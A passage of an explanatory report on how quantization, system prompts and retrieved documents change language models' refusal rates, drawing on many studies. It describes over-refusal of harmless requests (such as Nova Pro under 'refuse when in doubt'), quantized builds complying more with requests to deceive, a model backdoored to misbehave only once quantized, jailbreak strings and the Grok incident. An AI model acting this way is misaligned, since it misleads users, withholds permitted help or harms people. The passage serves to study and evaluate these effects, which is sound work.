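| Twice the rounding error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| The error with its sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Random errors of the same size (average of six) | +0.4 | −1.1 |

The random errors changed refusal by close to zero on average, which suggests that a disturbance of this size is not enough by itself to weaken refusal. The effect of the real error also grew with its scale and changed sign when Kaya reversed it. Neither reversed error produced a significant shift on its own, but both results differed clearly from those of the real builds. The evidence is weaker for Llama, where the three shuffled errors averaged −4.8 points, so part of its shift may be a more general response to disturbance. Six random draws per model is also a small sample.

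A random error can do harm even when its average effect is near zero. Single draws moved Llama by between −7.3 and +6.5 points. Each build is in effect one draw, so most builds could look neutral, as Prasad and Pal found, while some lose many refusals, as Kadadekar found. Kaya's other builds are consistent with this. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama's. Q4_K_M shifted neither model, although at 5.0 bits per weight it was no more precise than a round-to-nearest build that did shift Qwen2.5-3B.

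The two studies got different results even for what appears to be the same model in the same format. The refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ build of Llama 3.2 3B fell 22.7 points, while Kaya's build showed no significant shift. Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks, and the builds may have differed too.

Kaya's explanation probably doesn't account for losses of 50 or 60 points, which are several times larger than any that ordinary rounding caused in these experiments. Some conversions fail. Kaya made a GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B but excluded it because it predicted text so badly, and the degenerate output of Kadadekar's Llama 3.2 1B builds suggests a similar failure.

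The judge in Kaya's study, a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-14B, missed a lot of harmful content. In the tests with a supplied opening, it flagged 21.1 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful, compared with 38.3 percent under the human labels. Much of the gap came from a 128-token limit, which cut off many replies just as they began to comply. The shift was +19.4 points under the human labels (confidence interval +6.0 to +33.4), instead of +6.2. The direction of the Qwen2.5-3B result is therefore more certain than its size. Kaya was the only person who labelled replies, and only for the supplied openings. The evidence for Llama's drop comes only from judge models, though a second one, Llama Guard, also found a drop, of 7.2 points.

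Checks that take less compute did not predict which builds' behaviour would shift. With half the rounding error, Llama's rate of complying with jailbreaks was already 5.8 points lower, while its ability to predict text had barely changed. Measurements of internal activations did no better. Refusal in such models depends heavily on a single direction in those activations. Kaya found that several builds moved along this direction without any change in behaviour, and Kadadekar found it nearly intact even in builds that had stopped refusing.

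Serving software can also quantize the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far, without quantizing the weights. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. Mistral 7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals while its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 3 percent. No bit width was safe for every model. A cloud provider can turn this setting on without changing the model file, so a vendor who checks only the file would miss it.

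Testing the build that users will get also matters because an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after someone quantizes it.

### Uneven losses across kinds of request

Even within a single build, some kinds of behaviour change more than others. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, ran four versions of Qwen3-4B on 300 samples from each of several tests, with another model as the judge:

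| Share of responses that | 16-bit | 8-bit | AWQ | 4-bit (INT4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| complied with requests to deceive | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| fulfilled unsafe requests | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
| followed explicit instructions | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| succeeded at ordinary users' requests | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

The INT4 build scored 11 points higher than the original model on willingness to deceive but followed explicit instructions almost as well. A vendor who tested only instruction following would have missed the increase in deception. The AWQ build declined more than the INT4 build in instruction following but gave fewer unsafe answers than the original.

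The researchers did not repeat the runs or calculate confidence intervals. If the samples for each version were independent, chance alone could produce a difference of about 6 points in the unsafe-requests row and about 8 in the deception row. By this rough estimate, the rise in deception is probably real, but the 4.3-point rise in unsafe answers could be due to chance. Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that deception rose more because its test cases are subtler and sometimes morally grey, which fits the idea that near-ties flip first.

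Their results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show how a judge can count incoherent responses as unsafe. When the model was quantized to 4 bits, its rate of fulfilling unsafe requests rose from 56.7 to 77.6 percent. A separate check for repeated phrases flagged 42 percent of its responses as incoherent, up from 3 percent. These shares add up to more than 100 percent, so at least about a fifth of the responses must have been both incoherent and judged to fulfil an unsafe request. One reply to a request for an insult only repeated variations on "insinuating".

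### Bias in quantized builds

Refusal tests also miss harms that arise when a model answers an ordinary question. In an essay for Tech Policy Press, *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), Ferrara warned that a compressed model can pass every standard safety test and "still reach users measurably more biased". The essay draws on *QuantiBias*, in which he asked compressed versions of Qwen3.6-27B open-ended questions in eight languages. The questions didn't ask for a stereotype but left room for the model to volunteer one. In one example, a landlord wants advice about late-paying tenants, some of them students and some middle-aged.

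The refusal rate for plainly harmful requests stayed near 98 percent from 16 bits down to about one bit. On the open-ended questions, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge found stereotypes in 23.8 percent of answers at 5.2 bits per weight, 26.7 percent at 2.8 and 26.6 percent at 1.1. A model can therefore refuse reliably and still stereotype in about a quarter of its open-ended answers. But Ferrara did not run these questions on the 16-bit model, which may have stereotyped just as often, so his result doesn't show that quantization is the cause.

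Whether heavier compression appears to increase bias depends on which model judges the responses. By the labels of Qwen3-8B, which Ferrara used for most of the scoring, the rate of bias rose from 4.2 percent in the 4-bit build to 7.8 percent in the 1-bit build. By Claude's labels, it barely changed after a small initial rise. Qwen3-8B's figures deserve little weight because, in a smaller trial, its labels had no correlation with those of two outside judges. A second set of open-ended prompts provides better evidence. On these, both judges' labels showed more bias in the 2-bit build than in the 4-bit one, with the rate rising from 13.5 to 23.0 percent by Claude's labels. Across five other model families, any effect of compression was too small to distinguish from chance.

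According to the study, precision labels overstate how much a vendor has compressed a model by 11 to 40 percent, because the files keep some parts at higher precision. The essay also wrongly says that the labels understate the compression, by a factor of 3 to 14.

Other studies have found that quantization changes average scores modestly but changes many individual responses. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that quantization can make a model's output less toxic and slightly more stereotyped, especially under aggressive compression. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized models and found that up to 21 percent of responses flipped between biased and unbiased while the overall score stayed the same. The flips were most common where the model had been uncertain.

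### Repairing a quantized model

Several groups have tried to restore the safety that quantization removes. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) first measures the loss in two older models. It lists a harm rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat of 0.3 percent before quantization and 42.4 percent after compression to 4 bits with AWQ, but the second figure comes from an attack that searches for sampling settings that make the model less safe. Under the same settings the 16-bit model had a harm rate of 25.1 percent, so quantization accounts for about 17 points of the increase and the sampling settings for the other 25.

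Even those 17 points may not all come from rounding. At temperature 0.95, the harm rate of Gemma-7B-Instruct was 9.4 percent at 16 bits, 15.1 percent at 8 bits and 15.2 percent at 4 bits. Rounding to 8 bits is much finer than rounding to 4, so it should have raised the harm rate far less, as it did in Kaya's tests. Some other difference between the original and the AWQ builds may have contributed to the increase.

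The repair for AWQ builds identifies the weights that matter most for safety, keeps them at 16 bits and rounds only the rest, which makes the file larger. Under the settings that had produced a harm rate of 42.4 percent, the repaired Llama's rate was 25.0 percent, almost exactly the same as the original's. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) describes a similar method that also protects weights important for fairness.

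For other builds, Chen and colleagues retrain part of the compressed model. They give the same prompts to the original and the quantized copy, treat the original's reply as the better one, and train the copy to prefer it. They choose which weights to change using a score based on how strongly each weight affects the loss. In one 4-bit Llama build, changing 60 percent of the weights took 1.2 hours on a GPU and cut the harm rate from 42.2 to 1.8 percent. Changing only 20 percent took half an hour and left the rate at 13.9 percent. At 2 bits, the repaired model still had a harm rate of 12.4 percent. The tests measured harmful answers and general quality but not over-refusal, so part of the gain could come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

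Wee and colleagues try to preserve safety during compression. Before rounding, their method transforms the weights in a way that leaves the full-precision model's output unchanged but alters where the rounding errors fall. It chooses the transformation to make the compressed model resemble the finished chat model and differ from the earlier version without safety training. The comparison with the earlier version uses only the tokens on which that version and the chat model differ most, since safety training had the most effect there. The process took about 26 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22 for the method it builds on.

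They tested it with both the weights and the intermediate activations at 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone. Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 on SafetyBench at full precision, 57.5 with the best earlier method and 60.1 with theirs. On Qwen2-7B, their method beat the best earlier one by only 0.3 points. SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so a higher score means that the compressed model recognises more safe answers, not that it would refuse more harmful requests.

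## System prompts

A system prompt is text, so a vendor can rewrite it in minutes without changing the model file. The serving software uses the chat template to combine the system prompt and the user's message into one sequence of tokens. The whole reply depends on that sequence, so a new system prompt can change the probability that the reply's first token begins a refusal, as rounding the weights can.

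Evaluators usually leave the system prompt out or keep it short to compare models on equal terms. Larsen used no system prompt. In *RefusalBench*, a test of refusals in protein design, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models the same two-sentence prompt, which told them to be a helpful research assistant and answer as completely as possible. They decided against a third sentence about expertise in biosafety because it might have made the models more permissive.

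A product needs longer instructions. In *OFFTOPICEVAL*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) built 21 specialised assistants, including one for a bank and one for human resources. Each system prompt set out the assistant's role, which requests to handle or refuse, rules for resisting manipulation, a fallback reply and examples. Any vendor has to write something similar, and agent scaffolds add their own prompts, so users almost never get the prompt that the evaluators used.

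A developer's own result may also depend on a prompt that its customers won't use. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) lists the system prompt as a safeguard and reports that including a refusal policy in it greatly reduced the share of harmful requests that Grok answered. The card gives an answer rate of 0.00 for plain harmful requests but no comparable figure without the policy, so a company that builds on Grok 4 with its own prompt can't tell how much of that result came from the weights.

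### Caution and discrimination

A system prompt can raise the refusal rate by making a model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or by making it refuse more requests of both kinds. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, measures these two effects separately.

Signal detection theory assumes that each request gives the model an impression of danger on a single scale, and that the model refuses when this impression passes a threshold. The impressions from harmless requests form a bell curve low on the scale, and those from harmful requests form another of the same width higher up. Discriminability, written *d′*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the centres. A lower *c* means the model refuses more readily.

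Evaluators can calculate both from *H*, the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and *FA* (for "false alarms"), the share of harmless ones that it refuses:

*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

*c* = −[z(*H*) + z(*FA*)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(90%) is 1.28. A model that refuses 90 percent of harmful requests and 10 percent of harmless ones has a *d′* of 2.56 and a *c* of 0. If a new prompt lowers *c* to −0.4 and leaves *d′* unchanged, z(*H*) becomes 1.68 and z(*FA*) becomes −0.88. The model then refuses 95 percent of harmful requests and 19 percent of harmless ones.

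An evaluator who tests only harmful requests would see a clear improvement, with half as many getting through. They would see the same result if the model still refused only 10 percent of harmless requests, in which case *d′* would have risen to 2.93. The evaluator can distinguish these two cases only by testing harmless requests as well.

The difference matters because most users ask for nothing harmful. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, lowering *c* to −0.4 stops about one more harmful request and nearly 1,800 more harmless ones in every 20,000 requests. In real use, the number of harmless requests stopped would probably be smaller, because evaluators pick harmless test requests that sound dangerous, and ordinary requests seldom do.

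### Thirteen models under 72 prompts

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used this method to compare 72 system prompts on 13 models. The prompts belonged to eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or relying on evidence. Each family had three versions (vague, explicit, and explicit with a fallback for unclear cases), and each version had three wordings. Ten open-weight models received 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests under every prompt.

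The criterion was lower under the "refuse" prompts in all 13 models, averaging 0.30 compared with 0.55 under the "answer" prompts. For a model with the average *d′* of 2.37, that difference raises refusals from 74 to 81 percent of harmful requests and from 4 to 7 percent of harmless ones. Discriminability (*d′*) changed less, rising in some models and falling in others. After Gupta and Tanwisuth accounted for the model and the clarity level, the prompt family explained 29 percent of the remaining variation in the criterion and 8 percent in *d′*. The choice of model affected both much more than the prompt did.

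Clearer prompts also made models more willing to refuse. The average criterion fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with a fallback, while *d′* stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. Clarity may not be the only cause, because the fuller prompts also mention refusal more often. The vague "answer" prompts don't mention it, while the versions with a fallback tell the model to refuse clearly harmful requests.

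The evidence on frontier models is limited. Because of the cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30 requests each, and the set that all 13 models shared had only eight harmful requests. On that set, the prompt family again affected the criterion more than *d′*. This supports the general pattern, but eight harmful requests are too few to estimate any one model's *d′* reliably.

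The labels came from a small judge, Llama 3.1 8B, which was given only the responses. Gupta and Tanwisuth had a human rater check 105 of the final labels, and the rater agreed with 72. Most of the disagreements were over replies that withheld something and offered a safe alternative. The calculation of *d′* and *c* counts such replies as non-refusals, along with requests for clarification. A prompt that replaces blunt refusals with safe alternatives would therefore make a model look more permissive, even if the model provided nothing harmful.

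### A prompt written for safety

Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026), in *PSYCHOSAFE*, tested a prompt much more like one that a company might use. It tells the model to refuse dangerous requests in five areas, including self-harm and weapons, with a supportive message and a referral to professional help. It also tells the model to treat educational questions as ordinary ones. They ran Qwen3.5-27B on XSTest, a benchmark that pairs harmless requests that sound dangerous with similar requests that really are unsafe. The last two columns below follow from the rates they reported:

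| System prompt | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 13.2% | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | 63.0% | 12.4% | 1.49 | 0.41 |
| PsychoSafe | 78.5% | 24.0% | 1.50 | −0.04 |

Compared with the generic prompt, the PsychoSafe prompt left *d′* almost unchanged and lowered the criterion by 0.45. The model refused many more unsafe requests, but it also refused nearly twice as many harmless ones, despite the instruction about educational questions.

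On SORRY-Bench, another set of unsafe instructions, the PsychoSafe prompt did no better than the generic prompt. The model complied with 17.1 percent of instructions with no system prompt, 13.2 percent with the generic prompt and 13.6 percent with the PsychoSafe prompt. An effect as large as the one on XSTest would have cut compliance from 13.2 to about 6 percent. The PsychoSafe prompt did better than the generic prompt only when Barmina and colleagues reworded the instructions, for instance by adding persuasion or translating them. Across 19 such rewordings, compliance averaged 19.0 percent with the PsychoSafe prompt and 25.4 percent with the generic prompt. The two benchmarks use different judges, and XSTest counts partial refusals as refusals, so some of the discrepancy may come from the measurement. Either way, an evaluator can't assume that a prompt's effect on one benchmark will be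 the same on another.

### The same instruction in different models

Weidener and colleagues reran part of RefusalBench to find out how much their results depended on the neutral prompt. They used 36 protein-design requests, a third of them benign, a third borderline and a third dual-use, meaning that they involved toxins or the most tightly controlled pathogens. Each of five models answered every request five times under four conditions, which gives 180 answers for each figure below:

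| Model | No system prompt | Model is a senior researcher who weighs dual-use risks | User is a credentialed researcher | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% |

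Nova Pro and Mistral Large 3 refused nothing under three of the four conditions. An evaluator who had tried only those three would have concluded that the system prompt made no difference to either model. The fourth condition, an instruction to refuse when in doubt, raised Nova Pro's refusal rate by 87 points and Mistral's by 36. Much of Nova Pro's increase was over-refusal. Even if it refused every borderline and dual-use request, it must also have refused at least 60 percent of the benign ones to reach 86.7 percent overall.

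The two Claude models changed much less, partly because both refused every borderline and dual-use request under all four conditions, so only their answers to benign requests could vary. Adding a line that vouched for the user as a credentialed researcher, which a vendor might do to reduce refusals, raised Sonnet's refusal rate on benign requests from 41.7 percent with no system prompt to 61.7 percent.

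Weidener and colleagues attribute the stability of the Claude models to a filter that runs before the model, because Anthropic's servers returned most of the refusals as filtered content. If they are right, the stability is a property of the served system, not the weights. But a filter that ignored the system prompt could not have caused Sonnet's 20-point rise, so either the filter also processes the system prompt or the model itself refused some requests.

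A faulty judge nearly reversed the result for DeepSeek R1. One of the three judges gave the label "non-responsive" to 58 percent of the replies it assessed, including long technical answers. The main benchmark counts that label as a refusal, but Weidener and colleagues left it out of this comparison after reading some of the replies. If they had included it, DeepSeek R1 would have appeared to refuse less often when told to refuse if in doubt (77.2 percent of requests) than with no system prompt (93.3 percent).

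### Rules that exist only in the prompt

Much of a commercial system prompt describes the product's purpose. Lei and colleagues measured how often their 21 assistants refused off-topic questions from a general-knowledge exam. The questions were harmless, so these results don't show how the models would treat dangerous requests. In one experiment, they built up each system prompt from one paragraph to eight. Llama 3.3 70B refused 18.4 percent of off-topic questions with one paragraph, 84.6 percent with six and 70.7 percent with all eight. Length may not explain the increase, because they always added the paragraphs in the same order and more than half of the gain came with the fifth paragraph.

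Longer prompts also led some models to answer fewer relevant questions. Mistral 24B refused nearly every off-topic question under the full prompt, but the share of relevant questions it answered fell from 90.6 to 71.7 percent.

A change in criterion can't explain Qwen3-30B's improvement. Its refusals of off-topic questions rose from 29.8 to 82.3 percent, while its answers to relevant ones fell only from 77.1 to 71.2 percent. With off-topic questions in place of harmful ones in the formula, *d′* rose from 0.2 to 1.5. This is likely because a model learns during training which requests are dangerous, but can learn which questions a bank's assistant should decline only from the prompt. Gupta and Tanwisuth's finding that prompts mostly change willingness to refuse may therefore not hold for a vendor's own rules, such as a ban on discussing a competitor's products.

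Even a detailed system prompt offered little protection when Lei and colleagues disguised off-topic questions as relevant ones. Llama 3.3 70B refused only 4.2 percent of these. When they added a sentence after the user's message telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt, Llama refused 85.4 percent and still answered nearly all relevant questions. With the same sentence added, Gemma 3 27B answered only 37.1 percent of relevant questions, down from 73.7 percent. The position of an instruction can matter as much as its wording, and a change that improves one model's responses can make another model refuse questions it should answer.

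### Grok in July 2025

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler on X. According to the company's statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update the night before had restored outdated instructions, which stayed in place for 16 hours. In the same statement, quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), xAI described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model".

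xAI experimentally removed parts of the instructions and traced the behaviour to three lines. One told Grok to speak bluntly and not to fear offending "people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused.

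None of the three lines mentions harm or refusal, and the last two would look normal in a customer service prompt. Someone checking the prompt for instructions to break safety rules could easily have approved them. The account comes from xAI, the company responsible, which gave no refusal rates from before and after the update, so the size of the change is unknown.

VentureBeat reported that xAI promised in May to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub after someone made an unauthorised change to one of them. After an incident in July, the software developer Simon Willison pointed out that xAI was still updating the public copy by hand. A customer or researcher who tests with a published prompt may therefore be testing an old one.

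### Predicting the rate under a new prompt

A refusal rate on harmful requests is, on its own, a poor guide to the rate under another prompt, because it could reflect good discrimination or a low threshold for refusing. With the over-refusal rate as well, an evaluator can calculate *d′*, which measures discrimination and is more likely than the threshold to carry over. If the *d′* of 2.56 in the earlier example holds, a new prompt might give refusal rates of 90 percent for harmful requests and 10 percent for harmless ones, or 95 and 18, but not 95 and 5. A vendor can't tell from *d′* which of the possible pairs to expect.

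The developer measured a 97 percent refusal rate for the office assistant with no system prompt. If the vendor's two pages raised the criterion by 0.25, the average gap between Gupta and Tanwisuth's "refuse" and "answer" prompts, the rate would fall to about 95 percent, and the number of harmful requests the assistant does not refuse would rise by about 70 percent. The true shift could be much larger or go the other way, since the same sentence moved Nova Pro by 87 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by none.

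When a prompt explicitly asks for more or fewer refusals, the direction of the change is easier to predict than its size. The direction is much harder to predict when the prompt concerns tone or the user's credentials, as Grok's three lines and Sonnet's extra refusals show. The vendor therefore has to test the assistant with its actual prompt, on both harmful and harmless requests, and test it again after edits that seem unrelated to safety. A developer can't do this for every customer, but it could publish refusal rates for both kinds of request under a permissive prompt and a strict one. Customers would then know, before writing their own prompts, whether the model's refusals depend heavily on its instructions.

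## Retrieved documents

The vendor of the office assistant can read its system prompt before release, but not the passages that the assistant will pull from customers' files. Those passages enter the same input as the system prompt and the question, so they too can change whether a reply opens with a refusal. Several experiments have found that models give harmful answers more often when the input contains documents. Researchers disagree about how much this depends on the documents' content.

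### The retrieval pipeline

Developers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software first splits the stored files, known as the corpus, into passages. When a user asks a question, a retriever scores the passages for relevance. A keyword retriever such as BM25 looks for words that a passage shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. A vector retriever turns both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so it can match passages that use different words. The software takes the *k* highest-scoring passages and joins them to an instruction and the question, and the model replies to the result:

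reply = *G*(*i* ⊕ *D* ⊕ *q*)

Here *G* is the model, *i* the instruction, *D* the set of *k* passages and *q* the question, and ⊕ means that a template joins the pieces.

Every part of the retrieval setup can change after a safety test while the model's weights stay the same. The corpus changes whenever a customer saves a file. The vendor may switch from keyword to vector search, cut the number of retrieved passages (*k*) from ten to five to save money, or change the instructions so that a model previously limited to the documents can also draw on general knowledge.

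### Eleven models with Wikipedia

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) reported the first broad measurement of how retrieved documents affect safety. It tested eleven models, all since superseded, on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five passages from English Wikipedia. BM25 selected the passages from about 20 million, and the prompt instructed the models to use only those passages. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, labelled the replies.

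They also checked whether the passages themselves answered the harmful question. In 94.7 percent of cases none of the five did, and An and colleagues called such sets safe. The last column below combines the two columns before it in those proportions:

| Model | Harm rate, no documents | Safe documents | Documents with a harmful answer | All documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3% | 7.8% | 26.1% | 8.8% |
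| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5% | 2.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% | 2.9% |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5% | 11.7% | 49.2% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% | 12.8% |
| Mistral-V0.2 | 8.7% | 19.9% | 60.3% | 22.0% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% | 37.1% |
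| Zephyr-Beta | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% | 38.8% |

With retrieved documents, Llama-3-8B's harm rate rose from 0.3 to 9.2 percent, and 81.8 percent of its harmful answers came with safe documents. Safe sets made up 94.7 percent of all document sets, so they would have accounted for the same share of harmful answers if the documents' content had made no difference. The harm rate was four times as high with documents that contained a harmful answer as with safe ones, but most of those harmful documents concerned malware, so the questions may also have differed in other ways.

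The rate of harmful answers hardly changed for three models. Zephyr was already answering more than a third of the questions harmfully, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed at about 1 percent. Gemma's rate fell slightly, but An and colleagues attribute this to poor reading comprehension. Gemma refused 22.2 percent of harmless questions whose answers were in the passages, often because it failed to find the answer, while no other model refused more than 4.7 percent. With better reading comprehension, Gemma might well have given more harmful answers.

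An and colleagues read a sample of the harmful answers that came with safe documents, and describe two ways these answers arose. Sometimes the model put harmless information to a harmful use. For example, one passage described how police track fleeing cars by GPS, and Llama-3-8B used this information in advice on escaping the police. The model also added knowledge of its own to that answer, which it had withheld when asked the same question without documents. The researchers suspect that a request to summarise sources looks unlike the examples in safety training, so the model treats the topic as acceptable and tries to be as helpful as it can. They did not test this directly.

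Allowing the models to use their own knowledge as well as the documents barely changed the harm rates, which is consistent with the models having ignored the restriction to the documents. A single passage was enough to change some models' behaviour, and more passages tended to make it worse.

Retrieval can also make an attack fail. An and colleagues used automated search to find strings that made Llama-3-8B comply with harmful questions when it had no documents. Most of these strings stopped working once retrieval added passages to the input. A vendor who tested only without documents could therefore underestimate the harm from plain questions and overestimate the harm from this kind of jailbreak.

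### Four kinds of input

With a live retriever, it is hard to tell whether a model refused on principle or because the search missed the dangerous passage. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, therefore left out the retriever and supplied the documents directly. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write harmful questions that particular Wikipedia articles answer, and put 346 of them to five open-weight models under four conditions:

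- no documents
- the article that contains the answer
- articles on the same topic without the answer
- random articles on harmless subjects such as birds or gardens

The table shows how often each model gave the specific harmful content that the question asked for:

| Model | No documents | Article with the answer | On-topic articles | Random articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
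| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

These figures measure accuracy. The harm rates, based on a majority vote of three safety classifiers, were lower. Some correct answers described historical events or carried an education-only warning, and the classifiers did not label them harmful. As with accuracy, every model's harm rate was highest when it was given the answer and lowest when it was given random articles. With on-topic articles, the harm rates of Gemma, Llama and Ministral stayed about the same or fell. Phi-4's rate rose slightly from a very low level, and Qwen's rose more.

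Qwen refused to answer a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it was given no documents. With random articles, it replied only that they did not contain the information. With on-topic articles, it gave the same reply but added a list of considerations from its own knowledge. An and colleagues described this behaviour, but they found that safe documents raised the harm rate in most of their models, whereas Indira Saravanan and Fraser found a clear rise in only one of five.

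The questions may explain part of the conflict. An and colleagues included requests to write misleading speeches and to give financial or legal advice, which a model can fulfil without any particular fact. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out both kinds and asked for specific facts, so a model without the right article could decline simply because it lacked the answer. They also checked more strictly that the on-topic articles did not answer the question. The models and judges also differed, and nobody has rerun one study's questions with the other's documents.

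Indira Saravanan and Fraser take the low figures for random articles as evidence that a long input does not by itself make a model unsafe. But their instruction told the models to answer only from the documents, and a model that follows it will decline any question about explosives if its documents are about birds. The result shows that length alone did not make the models ignore that instruction, but it is weaker evidence about a product that lets the model use general knowledge.

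For the same reason, the researchers distinguish refusals because a request is harmful from refusals because the documents lack the answer. The second kind became more common with on-topic articles and even more common with random ones. A judge that records both as refusals will mistake a model's failure to find an answer for caution.

### Whether content matters

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, argue that the loss of safety in models given search tools is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". They tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini, letting each decide when to search. On SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful tasks, Llama 3.2 3B refused 82 percent without search, 65 percent with Wikipedia and about 61 percent with the web.

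Retrieving one document was enough to lower this Llama model's refusal rate, and retrieving up to ten in each of four rounds lowered it only a little further. Better search queries did not make the model less safe, although in a separate test they roughly tripled the share of relevant documents found.

These experiments changed the number of documents and the accuracy of the search. None of them compared documents that answer a harmful question with documents that don't, so they cannot show that content hardly matters. *RAG-Safety-Bench* made that comparison. In all five models, harm rates were highest when the articles contained the answer and lowest when the articles were random. If Yu and colleagues were right, the rates should have been similar. The accuracy table exaggerates the contrast, because a model is more likely to give a specific fact when the fact is in the text it receives,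 but the harm labels also show more harm with the answer than with random articles.

Yu and colleagues' own appendix also counts against the claim. With a vector retriever, the same Llama model refused only 36 percent of SafeArena tasks, compared with 65 percent in the main Wikipedia test. They also changed the agent software, so the retriever may not be the whole cause, but something in the pipeline other than the presence of documents accounted for the 29-point difference.

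A weaker version of the claim has better support. The documents need not contain anything harmful, as Qwen's replies show, and some of the change may occur before any document is retrieved. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that much of the change in refusal appears as soon as a model has a tool available. The models still detected that requests were harmful but applied a different threshold for refusing, much as they can under a system prompt. Yu and colleagues similarly suspect that instructions to search and summarise push a model towards finishing the task.

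If even harmless documents can make a model less safe, filtering out harmful ones will not help much. Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SafeSearch* on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model they had trained to answer questions by searching. Removing unsafe documents from its search results lowered its harm rate on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, from 36.3 to 35.2 percent. Before that training, the rate was 14.3 percent without search, 27.3 percent when the model could choose whether to search, and 51.0 percent when the software always added documents. Models that can choose whether to search sometimes don't, and Zhan and colleagues found the fewest harmful answers to plain requests in those cases.

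*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) found that two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, also tended to answer from memory when the search tool refused to supply results. This suggests that blocking a document won't reliably keep a model from answering. However, the test questions were unanswerable rather than harmful, so the result doesn't show that these models would give dangerous answers.

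There is little evidence on refusals in large current models. Yu and colleagues found that search reduced refusals less in larger models, but still reduced them. Gemma 3's refusal rate on SafeArena fell from 82 to 24 percent in the 1-billion-parameter version and from 91 to 70 percent in the 27-billion-parameter version. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes only a slight drop in refusals and redirections when Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, had live search. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the test questions would have broken the providers' terms of service, but the providers could run the same test on their own models.

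### Whether the safest model stays the safest

An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. The model rankings with and without documents agree fairly well, with a rank correlation of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same order), and the three worst models were the same in both. Much of the agreement comes from models whose harm rates were already far apart without documents. Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all had harm rates of 0.3 percent without documents, but 8.8, 9.2 and 1.0 percent with them, so the test without retrieval would not have helped a buyer choose among those three.

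In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Phi-4 was the safest model with and without retrieval, and Llama came second. Qwen was third safest without documents but the least safe when given either the answer or on-topic articles.

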